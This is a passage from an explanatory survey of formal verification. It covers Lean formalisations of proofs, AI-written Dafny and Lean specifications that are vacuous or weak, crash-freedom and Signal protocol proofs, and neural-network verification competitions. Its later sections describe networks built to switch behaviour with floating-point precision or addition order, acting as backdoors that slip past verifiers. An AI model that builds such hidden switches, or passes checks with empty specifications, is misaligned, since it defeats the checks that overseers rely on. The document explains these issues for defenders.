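Both proofs break F into simple waves. Each wave has a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers with size |k|. If F has r bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has a height of at most a constant times 1/|k|ʳ. Recovering φ from F can multiply this height by |k|, because some waves barely change in the chosen direction. Differentiating φ m times then multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ. With r = m + 4, the final height is at most a constant times 1/|k|³.

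The sum of these terms must be finite. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies k of size about s grows in proportion to s, so terms of size 1/|k|³ contribute about s × 1/s³ = 1/s² at each size, and the sum of 1/s² over all sizes is finite. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose result that leaves terms of size 1/|k|⁴, which shrink faster than necessary, so it requires one more derivative of F.

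The extra derivative does no harm in the Lean proof, because the theorem assumes that F has derivatives of every order. The paper's bound may still be correct, but a mathematician who cites it with four derivatives is relying on a claim that Lean has not checked.

A larger mismatch is in how the Lean code bounds the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The code proves a different inequality from the paper's by a different method, and avoids a theorem that the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues found that neither inequality can simply replace the other.

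They conclude that the Lean code gives no guarantee that the written proof is correct, and I think they are right. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and accept that Lean shows the theorem to be true. If the formal statement of the main theorem matches the paper's and a sound checker has accepted a proof of it, the theorem is true however much the lemmas differ from those in the paper. The lemmas matter to people who want to learn the method or use the intermediate results elsewhere, and for them the paper needs ordinary peer review.

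OpenAI does not appear to have answered the audit. Its repository describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. That description is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader could easily take the word to include the numbered lemmas.

Other mathematicians see similar limits to what a Lean check can show. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this as essentially an appeal to authority. He wouldn't say he knows such a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. Olga Holtz, whose comments Torres summarises, accepts that the Lean check establishes correctness but points out that it can't show who deserves credit for the discovery.

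A translator that repairs errors is unhelpful when the goal is to check whether the written argument is right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) notes that models are usually prompted to produce code that compiles, and suggests rewarding them for preserving the original's gaps and errors. In the polynomial example, such a model would have used the wrong factors, Lean would have rejected them, and the user would have learned of the mistake.

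### How accurate AI translation is

A high compilation rate is weak evidence of accuracy. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests AI systems on translating mathematical statements into Lean, and warns that the code can compile even if it omits a hypothesis or weakens the conclusion. Access to Lean's feedback helped an AI agent produce more code that compiled, but nearly half of this gain was code that failed a check of whether it kept the original meaning. If feedback raised the number of translations that compiled from 70 to 90 in every hundred, for example, nearly 10 of the extra 20 would be mistranslations, but a user who checked only compilation would count all 20 as improvements.

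The test sets contain errors too. The *Beyond Compilation* benchmark flags 18 of its own statements as defective, and *LeanReviewBench* (2026) cites two audits of mismatches in older benchmarks. Published accuracy figures therefore have some error. Figures for short exercises also may not carry over to research papers.

Research-level translation is also harder to score because most good formalisations differ from the paper, often on purpose, so a reviewer can't simply reject every difference. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collects 4,076 differences between Lean projects and their sources, each tied to a line of code and a sentence of text. It reports that even frontier models often use millions of tokens on a word-for-word translation before it turns out to be impossible. Many differences are harmless. For example, a paper might number a sequence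 from 1 and the code from 0, which leaves the theorem unchanged as long as every formula shifts to match.

AI systems can help with the review. The tool in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) matches a paper's results with theorems in Lean. A language model judges the meaning, and ordinary software checks whether the proofs are complete. The tool gave the right status for about 92% of 98 items from three projects. Repeated runs agreed on 96 or 97 of the 98, so running it again would repeat most of its mistakes. At the same error rate, it would misjudge about 23 of 290 theorems. The tool is accurate enough to decide which theorems a person should read first, but anyone who relies on a particular theorem still has to read its statement.

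### Translating the formal statement back

Back-translation is a popular check for readers who don't know Lean. An AI system that has not seen the paper translates the formal statement into ordinary language, and the reader compares the result with the paper's claim. If the formal statement omits a hypothesis, the back-translation should omit it too, and a mathematician can notice the omission.

Back-translation works less well when Lean and ordinary mathematics use the same symbols differently. A plain back-translation of the faulty Fermat statement is "for all natural numbers x, y, z and n with n at least 3, xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ". Many mathematicians would accept this because they take "natural number" to mean a positive integer, whereas Lean includes 0. The Goldbach condition would come back as "p plus q minus n is zero", which sounds right. It is better to ask the AI system to state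 every convention, including what happens at 0 and whether subtraction can go below 0.

Bastounis and colleagues object that back-translation is itself a translation, so someone has to check that it is faithful. An AI system might recognise a famous theorem from the general shape of the code and describe the theorem it expects. Back-translation therefore cannot guarantee that the formal theorem matches the paper, but it is still an easy way to find errors, because a difference between the back-translation and the paper shows the reviewer where to look.

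Another check is to have two people or AI systems write the formal statement separately, then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Any two theorems already proved in Lean are logically equivalent, so the misleading Goldbach theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. The comparison is useful if it covers the conditions inside the statements, for all values of the variables. In the Goldbach example, the reviewer would check whether (p + q) − n = 0 and p + q = n hold in exactly the same cases. The counterexample p = q = 3 and n = 8 can be used in Lean to prove that they don't.

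## Checking that a software specification says what users need

Reviewers of a formal theorem can compare it with the paper it came from. Software often starts from a request as short as "sort this list", so whoever writes the specification has to work out what the users need. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a first attempt might look like this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
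  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that begins `ensures` is a postcondition, which must hold whenever the program finishes. This one requires that no item in the output `b` be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts the program because an empty list has no items to be out of order.

A second postcondition, `multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Dafny then rejects the program above, and any program it accepts sorts correctly. But the two conditions cover only the input and the output. A program that tries every order until it finds the right one meets both, though with 20 items and a billion orders a second it could take 77 years. The conditions also allow a program that sorts the list and sends a copy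 to a stranger.

A *vacuous* specification allows any output. Deleting both `ensures` lines would make this one vacuous. So would adding a precondition (a requirement on the input) that no input can meet, such as that the list has fewer than 0 items. A *weak* specification, such as "the output is in order", rules out some bad outputs but allows others. A *wrong* specification conflicts with what users need. If someone types `>=` instead of the last `<=`, Dafny will accept a program that sorts backwards and reject the one the user wanted.

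Preconditions can be wrong too. *VERINA* (2025), a test of how well AI systems write verified code, gives an example in which a model required a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct items in a list, when k should also have been allowed to equal that number. The list 4, 4, 7, 9 has three distinct items, so the precondition wrongly excludes k = 3, and a program could return anything for that input and still have a valid proof.

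### Proofs with almost nothing to prove

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written programs come with a specification worth proving. The study reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and software translates the verified program into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

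The 99.1% is the share of programs that Dafny accepted, not the share of proofs that were vacuous. Even without a postcondition, Dafny proves some things, such as that a program finishes and never reads past the end of a list.

The prompt is the likely cause. It includes a sample program for the model to imitate, and that sample has no postcondition. Instead, it lists expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model probably copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues call this explanation plausible but not established, since they did not vary the prompt while holding everything else fixed.

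Of the 1,640 programs, 92.6% still passed HumanEval's own tests, but only 77.4%, or 1,270, passed a stricter set. Dafny had accepted 1,625, so at least 355 accepted programs failed the stricter tests.

The paper reports that only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed a check called the ensures-binding gate, which requires at least one postcondition to use a function or predicate from a separate specification file. Because the gate checks only names, a useful postcondition such as "the result is twice x" fails if it is written out in full, while a predicate that is true of everything passes. The 5.3% of programs with any postcondition is therefore a fairer figure to quote, though some of those postconditions may be trivial.

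Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which enforces the gate. Emergence AI's *VCG* describes "integrity checks that reject vacuous verifications", but that claim is stronger than the paper supports, given what the gate lets through. On two sets of Rust programming tasks, VCG produced 1,080 and 1,545 fully verified programs, of which 11.5% and 14.8% failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, but a weak specification can easily cause one. In the paper's illustration, the predicate `MaxCorrect` should define the largest number in a list but accepts any number that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes both Dafny and the gate.

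### Specifications written on request

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports almost the opposite result on nearly the same tasks. It tested three AI systems on CLEVER, a set of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, the system reads a short English description, writes a specification in Lean, and then tries to prove that it is equivalent to the benchmark's reference specification. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a valid specification for 159 of the problems, or 98.8%.

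Claude scored only 67 out of 161 (42%) by the benchmark's own standard. Most of the gap came from flaws in the benchmark. The audit found 80 reference specifications that were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all. For another 13 problems, the description had more than one reasonable reading, and Claude never arrived at the one used in the reference.

Forty-eight of the 80 faulty references contain mistakes in writing Lean. The most common was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". Suppose the requirement is that if a list isn't empty, the program returns its largest item. Written with "and", it requires every list to be non-empty, so no program can meet it for an empty list. Twelve references had missing or misplaced brackets. Without its brackets, "A and (B or C)" becomes "A and B or C", which Lean parses as "(A and B) or C", so a program that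 satisfies C no longer has to satisfy A.

The 98.8% combines three rounds of attempts with different prompts, one of which allowed up to four specifications per problem. Single rounds over all the problems gave 91.3% and 97.5%. "Valid" means that the AI system compared the two specifications and judged its own to be a fair reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected these judgements, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the findings about the benchmark.

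The two papers differ mostly in their prompts and in what they counted. The prompt that Vempaty and colleagues reproduced asked for a program and showed an example without a postcondition, and they counted a feature of the text. Sosso and colleagues asked for a specification, gave it its own place in the file and counted specifications whose meaning fitted the description. The models and languages also differ, but task difficulty can't explain much, because both sets of tasks come from HumanEval. A current model can usually specify a short function when asked but may otherwise leave the specification out, and readers can't tell which happened from the word "verified" on a program.

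Successful proofs also did little to expose the faulty references. Claude proved 34 programs correct against specifications or helper definitions that the audit found to be wrong.

### Crash-freedom in 123 libraries

Deployed software is much larger than a HumanEval task, and its users' needs are harder to write down. One way to avoid this difficulty is to prove a modest property that almost every user wants. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and recording any that crash it. Developers had already written small test programs that pass an input to a library. The project that Anthropic announced with the company Theorem in October 2026 used these test programs as its specifications.

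According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests across 123 libraries. They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error such as writing outside its own memory. The guarantee holds for every input under 64 MB. Fuzzing could not provide the same guarantee, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test individually.

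The specification is weak by design. An image library that turned every photograph black would meet it, and it guarantees nothing about a function that none of the 239 tests reaches. But it is hard to get wrong, and memory errors are among the bugs that attackers exploit most. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the attempt to prove that software meets it also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the memory set aside for some data) in the widely used library libexpat. Claude also proved a much stronger property of the Linux kernel's version of zlib, that it follows the published standard for the format.

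OpenNET lists several risks that the proofs don't cover: programs that run several threads at once, code that a program loads while running, and hardware that malfunctions. The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V processors. Most phones and laptops run different machine code compiled from the same source, and a proof about the RISC-V version doesn't automatically apply to that code.

Reports disagree about the size of the proofs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET both give 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a billion and links to the same announcement. OpenNET adds that the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. If each of the 239 tests is one program of roughly that size, the proofs total about 143 million lines, so 180 million is much more likely than a billion.

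### Security properties of Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which proves properties that are much harder to define. The paper verifies parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol. The proofs cover the handshake, in which two phones agree on a first secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during the conversation.

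The proofs show that an eavesdropper can't learn the key from the handshake and that the two parties can authenticate each other. They also show *forward secrecy*, meaning that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages, and *post-compromise security*, meaning that the conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe them as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

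AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications but not the agents that wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel verified it against the approved specification.

Users expect more from a private conversation than the four properties cover. An app could satisfy all four and still show each message on a locked screen or save it in an unencrypted backup.

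### Bugs in verified libraries

Customers often assume that a proof about part of a product covers all of it. In February 2026 this led to a public quarrel over Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic software. On 5 February the consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in three of Cryspen's libraries, along with a paper on the pattern it saw behind them. It has also titled a paper "verification theatre". Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith. On 12 February Cryspen replied with a long essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification. Symbolic Software published further bugs five days later.

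As a defender of verification would point out, a library can have valid proofs about some of its parts and serious bugs in others. Critics still have a fair complaint if the marketing led customers to believe that the proofs covered everything. To judge a particular bug, a customer needs to know whether it was in the verified code.

A bug inside the verified code is more troubling, because it usually means the specification was wrong. ML-KEM, for example, is a US standard for agreeing on secret keys in a way that should resist quantum computers. The standard is written in ordinary prose and pseudocode, so someone has to translate it into a formal specification. If a programmer copies a constant wrongly into both the specification and the code, the two still match and the proof succeeds. Running the code on the standard's published test cases, which give the right output for particular inputs,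 would probably expose the mistake.

SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced a joint project to verify "the correctness of all of the core RV-64 chips", the components that represent a processor's instructions. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the project had proved strong security properties, but only of certain parts of the system.

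Bug reports produced by formal methods are easier to trust than claims that there are no bugs. A developer can reproduce a reported bug on the real program even if the specification that led to it was poor, whereas a proof that no bugs exist depends on the whole specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe in *The proof is in the spec* how the head of Claude Code had a model formalise one of Anthropic's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but note that this does not show the code is now correct.

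### Testing a specification

The cheapest test of a specification is to turn it into a program and run it on outputs that someone already knows to be right or wrong. For the list 3, 1, 2, three versions of the sorting specification give these results:

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 1, 1 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
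| 3, 2, 1 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 2, 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The versions differ only on wrong outputs, so a tester who tried just the correct answer would not notice a problem. Vempaty and colleagues applied a test of this kind, called Post2Exe, to 1,316 of VCG's verified programs that had passed their hidden tests. Only 535, or 41%, also met the benchmark's requirements for preconditions and postconditions. The others seem to work, but their proofs don't establish what the task required.

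Another remedy is to damage the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. Suppose a tester deletes the line of a working sorting program that copies the last item. The output is still in order, so if the specification requires only that, the proof still succeeds, which shows that the specification doesn't depend on the deleted line. If the specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, the proof fails, as it should.

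Trying every possible change would take too long, so Tomb and Joshi's *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* gets the same information from the proof. A verifier typically shows that the program's statements, together with a violation of the specification, lead to a contradiction. Any statement that isn't needed for the contradiction could be replaced by anything else, so it counts as uncovered. Tomb and Joshi report that this method takes a reasonable amount of extra computing time and can detect vacuous proofs.

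Some uncovered code is harmless, such as a line that records the time in a log. More seriously, the method finds weak specifications but not wrong ones. If the specification requires a backwards sort, every important line of a program that sorts backwards will count as covered. The method also cannot reveal a need that both the specification and the program leave out, because there is no line of code to mark as uncovered.

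When a specification describes existing software, a tester can compare the two directly. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) applies this method to the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no precise written definition, so AI agents translated the program's functions into Lean line by line and compared each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total, had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

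The Anthropic project ran a similar comparison with whole programs, using an interpreter for part of Python that Claude wrote and proved correct against a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and real Python gave the same result on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. This is good evidence that the formal description matches Python as people use it, which the proof alone could not show.

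### A second specification

The CLEVER audit is good evidence that independently writing a second version helps find errors in specifications as well as in theorems. Comparing Claude's specifications with the references exposed most of the faulty references, whereas trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half. A program can satisfy a faulty specification without anyone noticing the fault, but a second specification will usually differ from the faulty one somewhere.

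The form of the comparison matters. CLEVER's equivalence theorem states that, for every program f,

(f meets P on every input) if and only if (f meets Q on every input).

Suppose P requires a number that is both even and odd, and Q requires a number larger than itself. No program meets either specification, so both sides of the equivalence are false for every f and the theorem holds, though P and Q have nothing in common. Claude proved two equivalences that held only because no program could meet either specification. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each specification.

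Two sound specifications for the same problem description can disagree. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of 105 problem descriptions. It produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched the reference, although many of the references were faulty. Most disagreements between sound specifications concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covered, such as an empty list. Only the person who wants the program can decide what it should do with such inputs.

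Agreement between two specifications is weaker evidence that they are correct if their writers learned from the same sources. Two AI systems that misread a standard in the same way will write equivalent specifications, and so will two people who copied the same tutorial. Testing against the real system can reveal the mistake, provided the tester doesn't substitute a simulator built from the same misreading.

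### Running time and secrecy

Some needs don't fit into the usual kind of specification. A Dafny postcondition describes the result of a single run and can't directly express how long the run took. Suppose a program checks a password of eight lower-case letters one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It meets the specification "accept the guess if and only if it equals the password". But an attacker who can measure the time precisely will notice when the first letter is right, because the program goes on to check the second. Finding the letters one by one this way takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, while trying every possible password could take about 209 billion.

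Secrecy is awkward for a different reason. If a program should keep s secret while it works on a public input x, the requirement is that

output(x, s₁) = output(x, s₂) for all x, s₁ and s₂,

where "output" includes everything an attacker can observe. This compares two runs, so nobody can tell from one run whether the program meets it. Programmers have workarounds. They can add a variable that counts steps and put a limit on it, or join two copies of the program and prove that their outputs agree. Either way, somebody has to think of the requirement first and decide what an attacker can observe.

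Keles doubts that some software has a single notion of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what an engine must do, but whether a seat is comfortable depends on taste and on who sits in it. Developers can still prove particular facts about an interface, such as that a button stays on the screen. Keles therefore wants them to name the properties they have verified instead of calling whole programs "formally verified".

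### The objection that nobody reads the proofs

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about programs could never earn the trust people place in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for gaps, simplify it and use the result in their own work. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would do this for them. Gavran (2026) returns to the argument in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, as engineers take up verification largely because AI agents write programs that no person fully understands.

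The usual reply is that nobody has to read the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This seems a good answer for the proofs themselves. No person will ever read 180 million lines of Rocq, and a human reader would check them far less reliably than Rocq's kernel does.

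In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis pointed out that what people want from a program is informal, so the step from there to a formal specification has to be informal too. Machine checking doesn't answer this part of their argument, because no checker can verify an informal step. People therefore still need to read specifications closely, as mathematicians read proofs.

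Keles recalls that people trusted the best-known examples of verified software, the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, because researchers staked their reputations on them, reviewers examined them and other teams built on them. Both programs still had bugs. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, while the number of people able to review it has grown much less.

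Reviewers still have to read far less than the full proof. At a minute a line, one person working full-time would need about 11 weeks to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs, but more than 50 years to read the 6.5 million lines of proof. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes what such a review involves. Most of the human work went into the definitions and statements, which took dozens of rounds of careful review, and a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The reviewers had Claude set the Lean code beside an English version, which made the work much easier. They found the review significantly less trouble than checking every argument in the original paper for mistakes by hand.

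## Allowing for rounding, sampling and other approximation error

In ordinary arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 1, and Lean can prove it. A program that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so near 100,000,000 it can represent only multiples of 8. The computer therefore rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, and the subtraction gives 0.

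Suppose a controller opens a relief valve whenever this difference is above 0. A proof about real numbers shows that the valve opens, but on the machine it stays shut. If the program subtracted first and then added the 1, it would get the right answer.

### The margin a proof needs

A single 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, about 6 parts in 100 million, but the errors add up over a long calculation. Neural networks spend most of their time on dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers term by term and add up the results. For lists of n terms, a standard result in numerical analysis is

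|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|x₁y₁| + |x₂y₂| + … + |xₙyₙ|).

This holds for any order of addition, as long as nu is below 1 and no number is too large or too small for the format.

For n = 4,096, a common width for a layer of a language model, nu is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², and the factor in front of the sum is 1/4,095. If the products average 0.1 in absolute value, they add up to 409.6 and the error can be as large as 0.1. To guarantee that the computed result is above 0, a proof therefore has to show that the exact result is above 0.1. A proof that one such result is larger than another needs a margin of 0.2, because the two errors may go in opposite directions.

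Rounding errors usually cancel in part, so as a rule of thumb the actual error is smaller than the bound by a factor of about √n, or 64 here. A certificate can't rely on this, because someone may have chosen the numbers to produce the worst case.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding automatically. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. At every step it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between them. In the valve example, the sum lies between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so the difference lies between 0 and 8. That range contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computed answer, 0. The range doesn't prove that the valve opens, which is correct because the valve stays shut.

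Interval arithmetic often gives bounds that are much too wide. Suppose x is between 0 and 1 and a program computes x × (1 − x). The true maximum is 0.25, at x = 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 because it treats the two factors as unrelated, as if x could be 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Splitting the range into halves lowers the upper bound to 0.5, and splitting it into quarters lowers it to 0.375. But when the input is an image, even a small one, halving the range of every pixel gives far too many cases to check.

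The excess also builds up from step to step. In two dimensions, interval arithmetic can describe only an upright box. If a calculation turns a square by 45 degrees, the box that holds it must be √2 times as wide. After 20 such turns, the square is upright again and its original size, but the box is 1,024 times as wide as the square. Each layer of a neural network mixes its inputs in a similar way.

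### Proving that a small change does not alter the answer

Neural-network verification usually checks that no small change to an input changes the network's answer. Suppose a network classifies an image as a stop sign, and every pixel can change by up to ε. For each image x in this range, let f(x) be the score for "stop sign" minus the highest score for any other class. The verifier has to prove that f(x) > 0 for every such x, or find an x where f(x) ≤ 0. A proof covers changes to this one image only. It doesn't show that the answer is right, since a network can be just as stable when it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

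Verifiers work through the network layer by layer, calculating bounds on each neuron. In the most common type of network, a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), known as a ReLU. A tiny network might have one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons a = max(0, x + 1) and b = max(0, x), and a final score of a − b − 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts a between 1 and 2, b between 0 and 1, and the score between −0.5 and 1.5, so it can't establish whether the score is always positive. But over this range a is x + 1 and b is x, so the score is always 0.5. Better verifiers keep such formulas instead of plain numbers, which lets the two copies of x cancel.

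This gets harder when z can be either positive or negative, because the graph of max(0, z) bends at z = 0. The verifier encloses the bend between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, for example, it can use the upper limit (z + 1)/2, which is exact at both ends but 0.5 too high at z = 0. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0, and the graph is straight in each. With 50 such neurons, there may be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵.

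No known method avoids this growth for every network, because a network can encode a logical formula. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems made this way. Each input represents a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "x or not y", for example, fails only when x is false and y is true. A neuron can detect this by computing max(0, y − x), which is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Other neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Some input passes all these tests if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so verification is at least as hard as satisfiability. Agarwal credits the proof that verification is NP-complete to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues.

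### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition between verifiers. In July 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had Claude Code write it over two months. The field had grown to 13 tools, from the seven ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

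The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. These are the winner's results on five of the problem sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
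| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Difficulty depends on more than size. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel change. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The designers cut them to two or three layers to make them verifiable at all, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of images correctly. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign problems.

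Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the test images would still be classified correctly if each pixel changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

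Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, at least 700 times as many as VGGNet-16. The competition's text problems used a classifier with only about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model turned each sentence and a set of paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checked the smallest box that contained all those lists. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 text problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

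Anyone can rerun a counterexample, but a "proved" answer must usually be taken on trust, and the scorers count it as wrong only if someone has a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The problem set's designers had already removed images on which a standard attack worked, so a tool that answered "proved" every time might have scored just as well. ACT's answers may be right, but we can't tell from the scores. The scorers found 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs from every tool.

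### Networks that change with the hardware

Many early verifiers modelled floating-point arithmetic inaccurately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard exploited this to find inputs that contradicted one verifier's robustness guarantees and to design networks that made another verifier give wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors inside the optimisation software that some verifiers rely on, and showed how to build a backdoor that depends on those errors.

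Interval arithmetic can remove rounding errors from the verifier's conclusions about the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network also rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit this difference. One contains a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The rest of the network uses the result as a switch. The network recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

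Another switch depends on the order of addition. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In that order, every step is exact and the result is 512. If 2²⁴ comes first, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds away each 1, and the result is 0. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic in the original order does no rounding, so both its bounds are 512 and it misses the 0 that the other order produces.

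Ordinary equipment changes the order in which numbers are added. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many units, and how it divides the sum can depend on the software and on how many images it processes at once. One of the networks, running the same software on a graphics processor, got 0.11% of digits right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

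All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested caught the network that changed with the number of images, but none caught the precision switch or the switch with 512 ones. The switch with 512 ones never triggered in the eight environments they tried, so it exposes a gap in the proofs but is not yet a working attack. The precision switch did trigger, and a developer might well verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and then run it in 32-bit.

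A certificate can close this gap by specifying the precision and the exact order of operations, provided that the deployed system follows both. A verifier can instead use the dot-product bound, which holds for every order. For the neuron with 512 ones, it allows an error of about 1,028 in either direction, so the verifier would treat 0 as a possible result. This widens the bounds throughout the network, so some harmless networks will remain unproved. A designer can also use fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a fixed unit. Adding them gives the same result in any order unless a total exceeds the format's range.

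Existing work addresses part of the problem. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, allows for floating-point error when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point error in certificates that rely on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

Rounding also makes some counterexamples ambiguous. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted it with a counterexample the rules accepted. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers ran every counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not count the counterexample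 against a tool that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that the validity of such borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

### Certificates based on random samples

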